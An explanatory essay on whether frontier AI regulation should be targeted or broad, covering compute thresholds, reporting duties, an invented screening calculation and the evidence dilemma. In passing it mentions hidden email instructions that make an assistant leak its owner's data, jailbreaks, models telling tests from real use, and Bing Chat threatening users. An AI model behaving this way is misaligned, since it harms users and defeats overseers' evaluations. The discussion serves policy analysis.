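# Targeted versus broad regulation of frontier AI, and the role of good information

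## What targeted and broad regulation of frontier AI mean

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws that apply to the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them. It is a small part of AI law. Many other AI rules apply to a particular setting, such as policing or power supply, regardless of which model is used there. Lawmakers in Brussels, Washington and Sacramento have argued since about 2023 over how broad frontier rules should be. A targeted rule applies to only a few developers, named risks or specified duties, while a broad rule covers many systems, actors, uses or kinds of harm at once.

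### Frontier models and the companies behind them

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a contract, write software and answer questions about chemistry, because its developer trained it on a huge and mixed body of data. (Researchers also say "foundation model", for a model that people can adapt to many tasks.)

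Policy writing uses "frontier" in two ways, which Toner and Fist (2023) distinguished in *Regulating the AI Frontier* after a series of workshops with academics, industry staff and civil-society groups. It can mean the most capable AI at a given time, so a model stops being frontier when better ones overtake it. It can also mean AI above a certain level of risk, which more and more unremarkable models reach as the field advances. *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), uses the second meaning and defines frontier models as foundation models whose capabilities could be dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. Toner and Fist found the first meaning more workable. A rule based on risk covers more companies every year as training gets cheaper, while a rule based on the most capable models keeps applying to the same few companies but stops covering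 last year's models, even if they are still dangerous.

Neither targeted nor broad regulation of frontier AI covers narrow systems. In one example from Anderljung and colleagues, researchers set a drug-discovery program to look for toxic molecules, and it found over 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. The program is dangerous but is not a frontier model, and Anderljung and colleagues would leave it to other laws.

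Developers are the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Deployers put these models to use, and may be hospitals, law firms or students with a homework app. Developers also deploy their own models through chatbots and sell access through an API (an interface through which other firms' software sends requests to the model). Some publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. There are few developers and a very large number of deployers because training a model is expensive and using one costs little. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues estimated that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars each to train, and that the next ones would likely cost far more.

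Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications and additions, used to train a model. During training, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and a program measures the error and slightly adjusts billions of parameters to improve the next prediction. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per fragment of text, so a hypothetical model with 500 billion parameters, trained on 33 trillion fragments, would take about 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

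Lawmakers have used training compute as a trigger, the measurable fact that brings a model or company under a rule, because a developer can estimate it before training starts and an outsider can verify it. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and warns that such nested proxies can stop serving their purpose. For instance, better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of compute.

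### Five counts of breadth

People who call a rule "broad" may mean any of five things.

The most obvious difference between targeted and broad regulation is who it covers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes a statute aimed at large developers as companies, rather than at models or uses. Toner and Fist describe the opposite design, which applies broadly but lets companies exempt themselves by showing responsible behavior, much as American copyright law protects online services that remove infringing material when notified.

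Rules also differ in which harms they cover, from a single one, such as help with biological weapons, to every harm a model could cause. Toner and Fist point out that discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly do not come from the most advanced systems, so a law confined to the frontier would do little to reduce them.

A rule also applies at some stage of a model's life: training, internal use by the developer's staff, release, or use by a deployer. Anderljung and colleagues see problems with waiting until release to apply rules, because thieves can steal a model before then, and because developers already run models internally and try them out on paid testers, which blurs the line between development and deployment.

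Fourth, targeted and broad regulation can differ in the duties they impose. An information duty requires a company to publish, report or give access to information, without requiring it to change its product. A substantive duty requires the company to do something else, such as pass a test before release, or to refrain from something.

Finally, regulations differ in how specifically they are worded. "Protect the model adequately against theft" is a principle, while a list of required encryption standards is a rule in the strict sense. According to *From Principles to Rules* (2024), specific rules give certainty and are easier to enforce, but they become outdated quickly and encourage box-ticking, while principles adapt better but cost more to enforce. The paper treats the two as ends of a spectrum and advises lawmakers to start near the principles end.

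Two invented rules show how these counts come apart.

The *care rule* reads, "A company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations shall take reasonable care that the model does not harm the public."

The complaints rule reads, "Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public shall publish, each January, the number of complaints that users made about it in the previous year."

| Count | Care rule | Complaints rule |
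|---|---|---|
| Who | Narrow: the few companies that can pay for such training | Wide: every firm, school or hobbyist with a public chatbot |
| Harms | Wide: any harm to the public | Wide: anything a user complains about |
| Stage | Wide: training through to application | Narrow: application only |
| Duties | Wide: an open-ended substantive duty | Narrow: a single information duty |
| Wording | General: "reasonable care" | Specific: one number, once a year |

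The care rule binds a few companies and could be very expensive for them, because nobody knows in advance what a court will find reasonable. The complaints rule binds thousands of companies, most of which can comply in an afternoon. A newspaper would probably call the care rule targeted, but it is targeted on only one of the five lines in the table.

A rule's breadth is also different from its errors in coverage. Lawyers call a definition over-inclusive when it covers cases that pose no danger, and under-inclusive when it misses cases that do. A rule can be both. The care rule, for example, would bind the maker of a very large, harmless translation model but miss a smaller model, trained by a better method, that explains how to make nerve gas. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson expects both kinds of error wherever one name covers many different technologies, and he gives artificial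 intelligence as one example.

### Width, timing and kind of duty

How broadly to regulate and when to regulate are separate choices, though debate often treats "premature" and "sweeping" as one complaint. A legislature can pass a one-page reporting duty for six companies before anything has gone wrong, or wait ten years and then pass a code for every firm that develops or uses AI. Anderljung and colleagues wanted to act early and narrowly. They called for targeted regulation in 2023, while judging that no general model yet appeared to have the capabilities they feared. Parson, who writes about technological risk in general, leans towards acting early and broadly. He argues that where waiting could bring serious harm and knowledge is limited, governments should be willing to control more than they would with full knowledge, and should keep the power to loosen the controls later. The choice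 between acting on thin evidence and waiting for proof, which policy writers call the evidence dilemma, is about when to regulate and doesn't settle how broadly.

Some kinds of duty are ready to become law sooner than others. In 2023, Toner and Fist thought duties to report information were ready. They favored a registry in which developers of frontier models would report training compute, key facts about data and design, test results, and their practices for security and risk. They thought a legal requirement to pass particular tests was premature because no agreed set of tests existed. They suggested that developers first report whatever tests they already run, and that regulators later turn those reports into specific requirements.

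The order makes sense because mistakes in information duties usually do less harm. A badly drafted information duty creates useless paperwork and at worst exposes a trade secret or a security weakness, whereas a bad substantive duty can keep a useful product off the market or give official approval to a dangerous one. The two kinds overlap somewhat, since a company that must publish its test results has a reason to run better tests, or fewer.

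### Two older ideas about what rule-makers cannot know

Regulating a technology in time was difficult long before AI. David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, gave this problem its usual formulation in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can still steer it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent," he wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Parson explains that this happens because the technology has by then gained constituencies with an interest in keeping it as it is.

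Collingridge thought his dilemma could be managed. One of his remedies, which later writers have taken up, is to prefer decisions that people can correct afterwards. Genus and Stirling complain that these writers undervalue his others, such as keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. Parson adds that history refutes the extreme version of the dilemma. Regulators were able to cut pollution from cars after millions were already on the road, partly because the pollutants were familiar even when the engines were new. In civil aviation and nuclear power, the paths to catastrophe were hard to calculate, but the limited number of facilities and their competent operators made it possible to build in many layers of precaution.

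Frontier AI doesn't fit neatly into this record. Parson counts AI as a whole among the hard cases, but only a few companies train frontier models. That makes frontier training closer to aviation than to AI at large, and the concentration should help a supervisor. Collingridge would have seen it less favorably, because he thought a system of many small units left more options open than dependence on a few very large ones with specialized, capital-intensive infrastructure.

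Collingridge's problem is that the information does not exist yet. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued against central economic planning by describing a different problem, in which the information exists but the central authority does not have it. Besides scientific knowledge, he wrote, there is "the knowledge of the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer will sail half-empty or an estate agent's knowledge of a passing opportunity. Such knowledge cannot reach a central authority as statistics, because statistics combine things whose differences matter to the decision. Hayek concluded that the person on the spot should make the decision, and that prices should supply what that person needs to know about everyone else.

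Hayek was writing about planners, but others have applied his critique to regulators. *Would AI-Enabled Communism Work?*, a commentary in Project Syndicate, observes that the critique has underpinned objections to all kinds of regulation for decades. *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, draws on the same tradition to conclude that neither state nor federal government knows enough to regulate AI effectively.

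That goes further than Hayek's argument supports. He conceded that a well-chosen body of experts may be in the best position when the knowledge is scientific, and much of what a regulator of frontier AI wants to know is of that kind, such as how much compute a company used, which tests it ran and what the results were. Companies can report these facts. His objection is stronger against a rule that tells engineers how to build a model, since their reasons for a design may never be written in a report. Another limit of the argument is that prices reflect scarcity very well but harm to bystanders hardly at all.

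A milder version of the complaint has wide support. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that legislatures and regulators lack the specialized technical knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements, and that relying too much on self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) also accepts that frontier companies have deep expertise, but objects to letting them write the rules that bind them.

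### The 2023 case for frontier regulation

*Frontier AI Regulation* appeared in July 2023 with twenty-four authors from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In a summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called it healthy to suspect industry bias. The paper's argument starts from three features of the problem.

The first is unexpected capabilities. Some skills, such as arithmetic or unscrambling words, seemed to appear abruptly as models grew, though researchers dispute how abruptly. Users find more capabilities after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its answers. A developer may therefore release a model without knowing everything it can do. The second is the deployment safety problem, which is that nobody can reliably control how a released model behaves. Users discover "jailbreaks",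 prompts that get around its refusals, and an outsider can hide instructions in an email that cause an AI assistant to hand over its owner's data. The third is proliferation. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the weights on public websites.

Anderljung and colleagues conclude from this that rules for particular sectors will not be enough. If nobody can predict who will find the dangerous capability, rules for hospitals and power stations will not cover a criminal with a laptop. On the five counts, their proposal is narrow in whom it regulates and which harms it addresses, but broad in the stages it covers, since it follows the model from development through release to later modifications. The narrowness in whom it regulates depends on their stated assumption that training will stay expensive.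 If millions of people could build such models, they say, more effort might have to go into regulating use and defending against misuse.

They propose three building blocks. The first is a process for setting and revising safety standards. The second is a way to enforce those standards, which could range from voluntary certification through fines to licenses, with licenses only for the riskiest activities. The third is visibility, meaning regulators' ability to see into frontier development through disclosure, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. They warn that without visibility, regulators may choose the wrong targets or tools. Visibility partly addresses both of the older problems, because it lets regulators learn about harms sooner and gives them some of what the companies know about those harms.

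Their appendix sketches how such learning could narrow a rule. A regulator would exempt every model expected to perform worse than one already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, and the exemption would widen as more models tested safe. They doubted this would be easy, because a new algorithm or better data can make a seemingly weaker model more capable than the one already tested. Reason Foundation's later *California's AI law works by staying narrow* expresses a similar hope, describing the reports required by California's SB 53 as a source of the information lawmakers need to refine future rules.

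The general claim is that good information makes rules narrower and more durable. Lawmakers who know which models and practices are dangerous can leave the others alone, and rules aimed at the actual source of danger should need less rewriting when the technology changes.

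## How better information can make a rule narrower

Whether a model is dangerous depends on what it can do, who uses it and which safeguards surround it. Nobody knows all of this when a law passes, so lawmakers have to base the law on a fact that people can check and that tends to go with danger. Speed limits, for example, rely on a car's speed, which police can measure, because they cannot measure how likely the driver is to kill someone.

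*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three stand-ins for the danger a model poses. Training compute is the easiest to measure but tracks the danger least closely. Capabilities measured by tests track it more closely, and estimates of risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm, track it most closely. Some industries use risk estimates directly. In American aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can confidently produce a comparable figure for an AI model, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that companies use limits on risk to help choose limits on capability, and then base their decisions mainly on capability.

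When a rule uses a rough proxy for risk, such as training compute, a low threshold covers many harmless models and a high one misses dangerous ones (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. The main argument for better information is that it can give lawmakers a more accurate proxy, which can reduce both errors at once.

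*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the leading AI companies, points out that imperfect proxies are often easier to administer and more predictable for the companies. By contrast, a developer can't know in advance how a capability test will turn out.

### What lawmakers can change once they know more

The simplest way to use better information is to change the threshold at which a rule applies. Heim and Koessler would raise a compute threshold if the models just above it proved to pose little risk, and would consider lowering it as algorithms improved. They would also add other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users, where compute alone had become a poor guide to risk.

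Regulators who know which models are dangerous must still decide what to require, and of whom. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a mathematical model of a regulator, a company that builds a general-purpose AI, and a specialist company that adapts the AI to one use. The regulator first sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. If the minimum is weak and applies only to the specialist, the final product can be less safe than it would be with no regulation. A plausible reason is that the first company knows the specialist must reach the minimum anyway, and so spends less on safety itself. This result is theoretical and isn't based on data from real companies. Even so, a legislator choosing which of the two companies to regulate would need to know how they divide the safety work.

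Information can also show that a trigger or a duty has stopped working. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, recommends a system for reporting harmful incidents after release, and describes it as a first step towards measuring the benefits and costs of regulation from data. This feedback matters more for narrow rules than for broad ones. A court can apply a "reasonable care" standard to a danger that nobody foresaw, but a rule that names one capability does not cover a danger that comes from another, so the harm may grow even while every company fully complies.

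### The argument for responsible reporting

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information about their models with governments, with one another and with independent experts. The paper argues that policymakers with this information "could design more targeted and robust regulatory infrastructure".

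Kolt and colleagues set three goals for reporting. The first is awareness of risk. When they wrote, the nonprofit Partnership on AI's AI Incident Database held more than 2,000 reports, but these covered harms that released systems had already caused. Kolt and colleagues also want reports of near misses, vulnerabilities and risks that developers expect. The second is better practice within the industry. A developer that learns of a rival's safety problem can revise its own safety framework, and outside scrutiny gives careless developers a reason to spend more on safety.

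The third goal is regulatory visibility, one of the building blocks Anderljung and colleagues also proposed in 2023. After a report of a new biological capability, for example, national security experts in government might propose more tests for it. Kolt and colleagues also list updating compute thresholds as a possible response. Only this third goal leads directly to narrower rules. The other two could make models safer without any new rule, which would leave lawmakers with less to regulate.

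President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, shows how a reporting threshold can be more targeted. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order's reporting duties initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the threshold for models trained mainly on genetic sequences was 10^23, a thousand times lower. Policymakers worried about biology in particular can set a separate threshold like this without covering small translation models and chatbots.

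*Responsible Reporting* is a proposal and does not test its claim about targeted rules. It does not compare rules lawmakers wrote with and without such reports, or count how many companies each would cover. Much of its support comes from other industries, but those examples support the claim less than they first seem to. Aviation regulators can carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology, and financial regulators have privileged access to new products, so both have strong powers as well as information. The rules in these industries are also not especially narrow. Regulators know a great deal about aircraft and have used that knowledge to write long, detailed rules for almost every part of them. Good information probably does make rules more precise, but precise rules can still be long.

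### General principles first, specific rules later

Lawmakers can also word a duty more specifically when they know more. *From Principles to Rules* contrasts a specific rule, such as a speed limit, with the principle "drive at a reasonable speed." The government needs a fair idea of which speeds are safe before it can set a limit of 70 miles per hour, while the principle leaves drivers to work that out.

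Specific rules also often cover too much or too little, and they give companies little reason to invent better safety measures, since the old ones already satisfy the law. Principles largely avoid these problems, but regulators may apply them arbitrarily. And because each company decides for itself what a principle requires, it can be unclear who is responsible when things go wrong.

The paper suggests several questions to ask before making a requirement specific. The two most relevant here are how well people understand the risk and whether anyone knows what behavior would reduce it. According to the paper, people understood the risks of frontier AI poorly in 2024, and many safety practices were still new. It therefore recommends starting with requirements closer to broad principles than to detailed rules, with more specific rules likely to follow as good practice emerges. Reporting is a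 partial exception, because lawmakers can already specify which categories of information they want.

A government that starts with principles still has to gather information, but it does more of that work during enforcement and less during drafting. Under the paper's proposal, regulators would closely watch how each developer complied. They might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough, and some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. The proposal assumes that judging a company's safety measures is much easier than prescribing them. If regulators could not judge those measures either, the principles would constrain only the companies that chose to take them seriously. The paper accepts that if its assumptions are wrong, an approach that relies more on rules might be better.

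American nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with specific rules and moving towards principles from the 1990s. The government's own experts wrote the early rules, and at first they knew more than the industry because the military had developed the technology. Those rules did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, yet people considered them too burdensome. So a regulator that knows the machinery well but has the wrong idea of how accidents happen can write rules that are both too burdensome and too weak.

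### An invented example with sixty models

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much information can improve a narrow rule, and how such a rule can fail. Suppose there are 60 models, 4 of them are dangerous, and nobody knows which. Lawmakers want to impose full duties, such as outside audits and strict security, on the dangerous ones.

They could write a compute rule that puts full duties on the 30 models with the most training compute. The rule would cover three of the four dangerous models but would not cover the fourth, which is smaller.

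Or they could write a screening rule that requires every developer to test its model and applies full duties only to models the test flags. Suppose the test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the others. On average, it flags 3.6 of the 4 dangerous models (0.9 × 4) and 5.6 of the 56 harmless ones (0.1 × 56), so full duties apply to about 9 models.

| Rule | Models to test | Models under full duties | Dangerous models under full duties |
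|---|---|---|---|
| Compute rule | 0 | 30 | 3 |
| Screening, 90% detection | 60 | 9.2 | 3.6 |
| Screening, 50% detection | 60 | 7.6 | 2 |

With a good test, screening is clearly better than the crude compute rule, because it puts full duties on less than a third as many models and still catches more of the dangerous ones. If developers test carelessly and detection falls to 50%, screening catches only 2 dangerous models, while the compute rule catches 3. The two rules catch the same number when detection is 75%, since 75% of 4 is 3.

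Screening also costs money. If one test costs a tenth as much as full duties for one model, testing 60 models costs as much as full duties for 6. The total cost is then about the same as full duties for 15 models, half that of the compute rule. Screening stays cheaper than the compute rule until a test costs about 35% as much as full duties. However, the developers of the 30 smaller models, whom the compute rule would have left alone, now have to pay for tests.

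The regulator might not notice that the test was missing half of the dangerous models. The test would flag about eight models, compared with about nine when it works well, because most of the flags are false alarms in both cases. To find out how good the test is, the regulator would have to try it on models it already knows to be dangerous, and there may be very few of those.

The compute rule catches its 3 dangerous models even if developers test badly, and a rule that put full duties on all 60 models would catch all 4 dangerous ones. A narrow rule therefore depends more on accurate information than a wide one does. The screening rule also gives developers a worse incentive, because a developer that fails to find a danger escapes the full duties. Under the compute rule, a developer can escape them only by using less compute, which generally makes the model less capable too, as Heim and Koessler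 note.

They recommend combining the two approaches, with compute as a first filter and capability tests to help decide which safeguards a model needs. In the example, testing only the 30 largest models would catch 2.7 dangerous ones on average, fewer than the compute rule alone, because the filter misses one and the test misses some of the rest. Setting the filter lower works better. If the 50 largest models included all 4 dangerous ones, testing those 50 would catch 3.6 on average and spare the ten smallest developers the test. Lawmakers can set a wide filter when the only immediate consequence for a harmless model is a test.

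### Limits of the argument

The most immediate worry is that a reporting duty can encourage careless testing. Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a legal duty to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes the related point that developers in safety-critical fields generally have an incentive to suppress evidence of danger when no law requires documentation and nobody outside examines it.

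Together, these two points raise a problem for Toner and Fist's suggestion that developers first report whatever tests they already run, because a company could avoid reporting bad results by running fewer tests. Requiring particular tests would prevent this, but lawmakers would then need an agreed set of tests, which Toner and Fist found was missing.

Protection from liability might encourage companies to report more. Kolt and colleagues suggest safe harbors, which would shield companies from liability arising from what they report, together with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also favored safe harbors, so that risks come to light early enough for someone to act. Depending on how lawmakers draft them, however, safe harbors could make it harder for people harmed by a model to use a company's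 own reports against it in court.

Even a test that is run honestly becomes less useful once companies know how it works. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) analyzes a regulator whose test passes a publicly known share of non-compliant models. Suppose that share is 5% and entering the market is worth $1 billion. Applying is then worth $50 million on average to a company with a non-compliant model, so it will apply unless the fee or the penalty for failing is larger than that. If it may submit fourteen variants, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is slightly above 50%. Koessler and colleagues warn that a legal limit on risk may also give companies a reason to produce artificially low risk estimates.

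Better information helps lawmakers fit a rule to the danger, and sometimes that means a broader rule, because the danger may be wider than they thought. Early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, which Kolt and colleagues cite as a case of regulators being caught off guard. The final Act does cover them, with extra duties for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, so learning more about AI made that law broader. Bommasani and colleagues give a technical reason to expect more such cases. Models from different developers often share the same weakness, and a jailbreak that works on one may work on many others. A regulator who learned this from an incident at one company would have good reason to extend a rule to all developers.

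Developers also cannot report what they don't know. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies alone cannot fully understand such a new technology, especially its harms, and that finding what they miss requires outside evaluators.

Finally, lawmakers may know about a risk and still not know what to do about it. Tests might show that a model can help an amateur make a pathogen before anyone has found a reliable way to prevent this. Some of the remaining questions are also not factual. Koessler and colleagues point out that any limit on risk involves value judgments, such as how to weigh harms against benefits and how much to spend on reducing a danger. Legislators who agree on every test result could therefore still vote differently.

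Others could also agree on the remedy and still do nothing. Bommasani and colleagues report the complaint that disclosure can become "transparency washing", a show of openness that changes nothing, and they concede that transparency alone does not repair harm. They suggest, among other things, planning in advance how the government will analyze the information and use it to make decisions. Lawmakers could put such a plan in the statute, for example by directing an agency to lower a threshold if tests find a named capability in models below it. Passing that provision would still take political will, but lawmakers could decide how to respond to the test results before any particular company had a product to defend.

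## Deciding whether to regulate now or wait

AI developers release more capable models every few months, but evidence about those models' effects takes longer to collect. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) trace the evidence dilemma to this difference in speed. They write that for policymakers, "acting too early can lead to entrenching ineffective interventions", but "waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable" to serious harm.

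The previous edition, from January 2025, said that early measures "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", in a passage that Bommasani and colleagues quote in the California report. A legislature can repeal a rule that turns out to be unnecessary. The 2026 edition adds the concern that it won't, and much of the case for waiting depends on that concern.

The dilemma is worse for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues report that there is now robust evidence about harms from AI-generated media and about AI finding weaknesses in software. Evidence about capabilities that don't exist yet comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. A legislature that waits for better evidence won't always get it, because tests may become harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues also report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so a dangerous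 capability could go undetected before release.

### The case for waiting

In finance, a real option is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. A mining company that owns an undeveloped copper site holds one. It can dig if the price rises and leave the site alone if the price falls, and this choice is worth something even if the company never digs. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, applies the idea to AI law. A legislature that passes a rule now gives up the chance to write a better one after seeing where problems arise. So the benefits of an early rule should exceed its costs by at least the value of that lost chance.

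Rinehart adds that existing law still applies to AI while legislators wait. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, besides consumer protection, product recalls and court cases. He admits that uncertainty about future rules burdens companies, which often ask for a federal statute for that reason, but he thinks hurried state laws could leave everyone worse off. For existential risks, he considers detection more important than prevention.

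The option to regulate later is valuable only if lawmakers can still use it when they need to. A company that delays opening a copper mine can still extract the copper later, but nobody can call back a released pathogen or a stolen model. The theory that recommends delay before an irreversible investment also recommends caution before an irreversible harm, because preventing the harm keeps choices open too. American lawmakers may also be unable to act quickly once they want to. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026), an essay on AI governance, notes that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023.

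Rinehart's remark about detection is hard to reconcile with simply waiting. Recalls and lawsuits usually begin after a product has hurt someone. To detect a danger earlier, a government needs someone to look for it and report it, which an information duty provides.

The slowness of Congress is also a reason to wait, though, because Congress seldom repeals laws once it has passed them. Winter and Bullock, who want some measures now but no heavy regulation yet, say regulation is harder to undo than people expect. One of their examples is the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress passed to deal with home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. Another example is nuclear power. They argue that overregulation kept this clean source of energy from becoming cheap, and that air pollution from other energy sources has probably killed hundreds of thousands of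 people as a result.

The nuclear example is much stronger than the tape recorder example. A law about obsolete tape recorders wastes some effort but does little lasting damage, while a rule that still applies to a useful technology can do harm for decades. How well the comparison applies to AI depends on the kind of rule, because costly construction requirements could suppress an industry in a way that an annual reporting requirement could not.

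Some skeptics want to see harm before lawmakers act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* collects and responds to several of their statements, and warns against treating the speakers as a single group. In 2024, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected to California's frontier AI bill, SB 1047, because they saw little scientific evidence of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Governor Gavin Newsom then vetoed the bill. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would keep to existing rules until people understand the marginal risk of AI, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a probability of catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful because there are no past cases to check such estimates against.

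These skeptics have a point. If an imagined catastrophe is enough to justify a rule, lawmakers have no basis for rejecting any rule, because somebody can always imagine a catastrophe. Pointing to the high stakes doesn't solve this. Winter and Bullock observe that powerful AI might also prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war, so slowing it down also risks catastrophe.

But a record without disasters is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. *Pitfalls* notes that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and that this record helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. Even if every flight had carried a one-in-ten chance of disaster, the shuttle would have had about a 39% chance of completing nine flights in a row (0.9⁹). If regulators wait for a rare and very large harm to happen before they act, they accept at least one case of it.

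Casado's demand to compare AI with older tools is easier to accept. Bommasani and colleagues also tell California's policymakers to focus on marginal risk, but they think researchers can study it before anyone is hurt.

### The case for acting early

In October 2024 Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, a post asking governments to act within eighteen months. One of its two reasons for urgency is the speed of technical progress. On SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, the best score the post cites had risen from about 2% to 49% in a year. On the hardest part of GPQA, a set of science questions, scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3% in under a year, while human experts scored 81.2%. Anthropic thought that the extra help models gave to people trying to make biological or chemical weapons was still small but growing fast.

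The other reason for acting now is political. Anthropic warned that if governments delay, they may end up with "poorly-designed, knee-jerk regulation" that slows progress without preventing harm. The post doesn't explain how this would happen, but the pattern is familiar from other industries. A disaster creates urgent demand for action, and legislators pass whatever bill is ready. In calmer times, they can write narrower rules because they have time to find out which companies and practices matter.

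Anthropic asked that developers be required to publish safety frameworks and risk evaluations, with some way of verifying them. It also asked that regulation give developers a reason to make those frameworks effective, and that the rules be simple and "as surgical as possible".

Anthropic is an interested party. It modeled its proposal for regulation on its own safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it had adopted in September 2023. A company that already has such a framework loses little when the law requires one, while a rival without one must develop it. But the post is not entirely self-serving. In it, Anthropic concedes that companies required only to publish their practices could comply by declaring very weak ones, and it asks for rules to prevent this.

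By April 2026, when the eighteen months ended, the technical part of the warning had proved fairly accurate. In about late 2023, Anthropic had predicted that AI might pose real risks in cyberattacks and weapons within two to three years. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence from before December 2025, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Winter and Bullock cite reporting that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws, many critical. They add that releasing such a model publicly without warning would probably have been legal.

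The evidence on biological weapons was less clear. Several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices. The tests did not show that the models would help, and Bengio and colleagues say it remains hard to tell how much practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials, still hold people back. Much of the evidence also came from the developers themselves, so it is only a partly independent check on a developer's prediction.

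The political half of the warning had hardly been tested, because governments had neither fully met the deadline nor passed a panicked law. California and New York had enacted statutes that require frontier developers to publish their policies on catastrophic risk, and the European Union had a code of practice with reporting requirements. Winter and Bullock still described frontier development in the United States as almost entirely unregulated. They also observed that the state laws essentially required companies to produce documents they were already producing voluntarily. Governments had therefore adopted mainly the part of Anthropic's proposal that was least burdensome for Anthropic.

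In the California report, Bommasani and colleagues make a less self-interested argument for early action. They argue that evidence includes modelling, simulation, deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and comparison with earlier technologies, as well as harm that has already occurred. They write that nobody has to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it could cause extensive harm.

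Their longest example of a missed early opportunity is internet security. The Defense Department built the first networks for a small community whose members trusted one another, with little protection against hostile users. Researchers saw the danger early. A 1976 article documented 339 computer-related crimes from 1974, with an average loss of $544,000, and suggested ways to make systems more secure, but policymakers kept responding to incidents one at a time.

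In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program intended to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of his control and within a day had compromised 5–10% of all connected machines. Morris became the first person convicted under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 and was sentenced to probation, a fine and community service. His conviction did not address the weaknesses he had exposed. By 2002, when a study described the internet's much larger and more varied population of users and companies, the early design choices were effectively permanent.

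Bommasani and colleagues conclude from the history that policymakers have limited time to build in safety, and that without specific rules, courts will deal with harm case by case after it happens. The history is convincing about lock-in but less so about its cost, because the estimates conflict. They put the damage to the United States at millions of dollars a year, but they also put consumer losses at 0.9% to 4.1% of GDP, which would be hundreds of billions.

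Winter and Bullock draw the opposite lesson from the same history, citing the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet as an example of restraint that worked out well. The two readings are compatible because they concern different decisions. The government owned the early network and could have asked for better security without regulating anyone, while Winter and Bullock praise its restraint toward private companies. Most frontier AI belongs to private companies, so a government can't design in the protection it wants. But it can still ask for information and secure storage of models early, before customers and other software depend on insecure practices.

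The California report's climate example shows the promise of modelling. ExxonMobil's researchers predicted global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy decades ago, while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. In 2006 the British government's Stern Review estimated that inaction could cost the world 5% to 20% of GDP in the long run, against about 1% a year for reducing emissions. Climate modellers could work from well-understood physics, but no comparable theory predicts what a larger AI model will be able to do. A lawmaker therefore has less reason to trust a forecast of AI harm, even one made in good faith.

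### How a demand for proof can block the evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* questions whether more evidence will arrive if lawmakers wait for it. Developers hold much of the information about their models and can choose what to release. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes became aggressive and threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and organizational choices that led to it, so other developers and researchers missed a chance to learn from a harmless failure.

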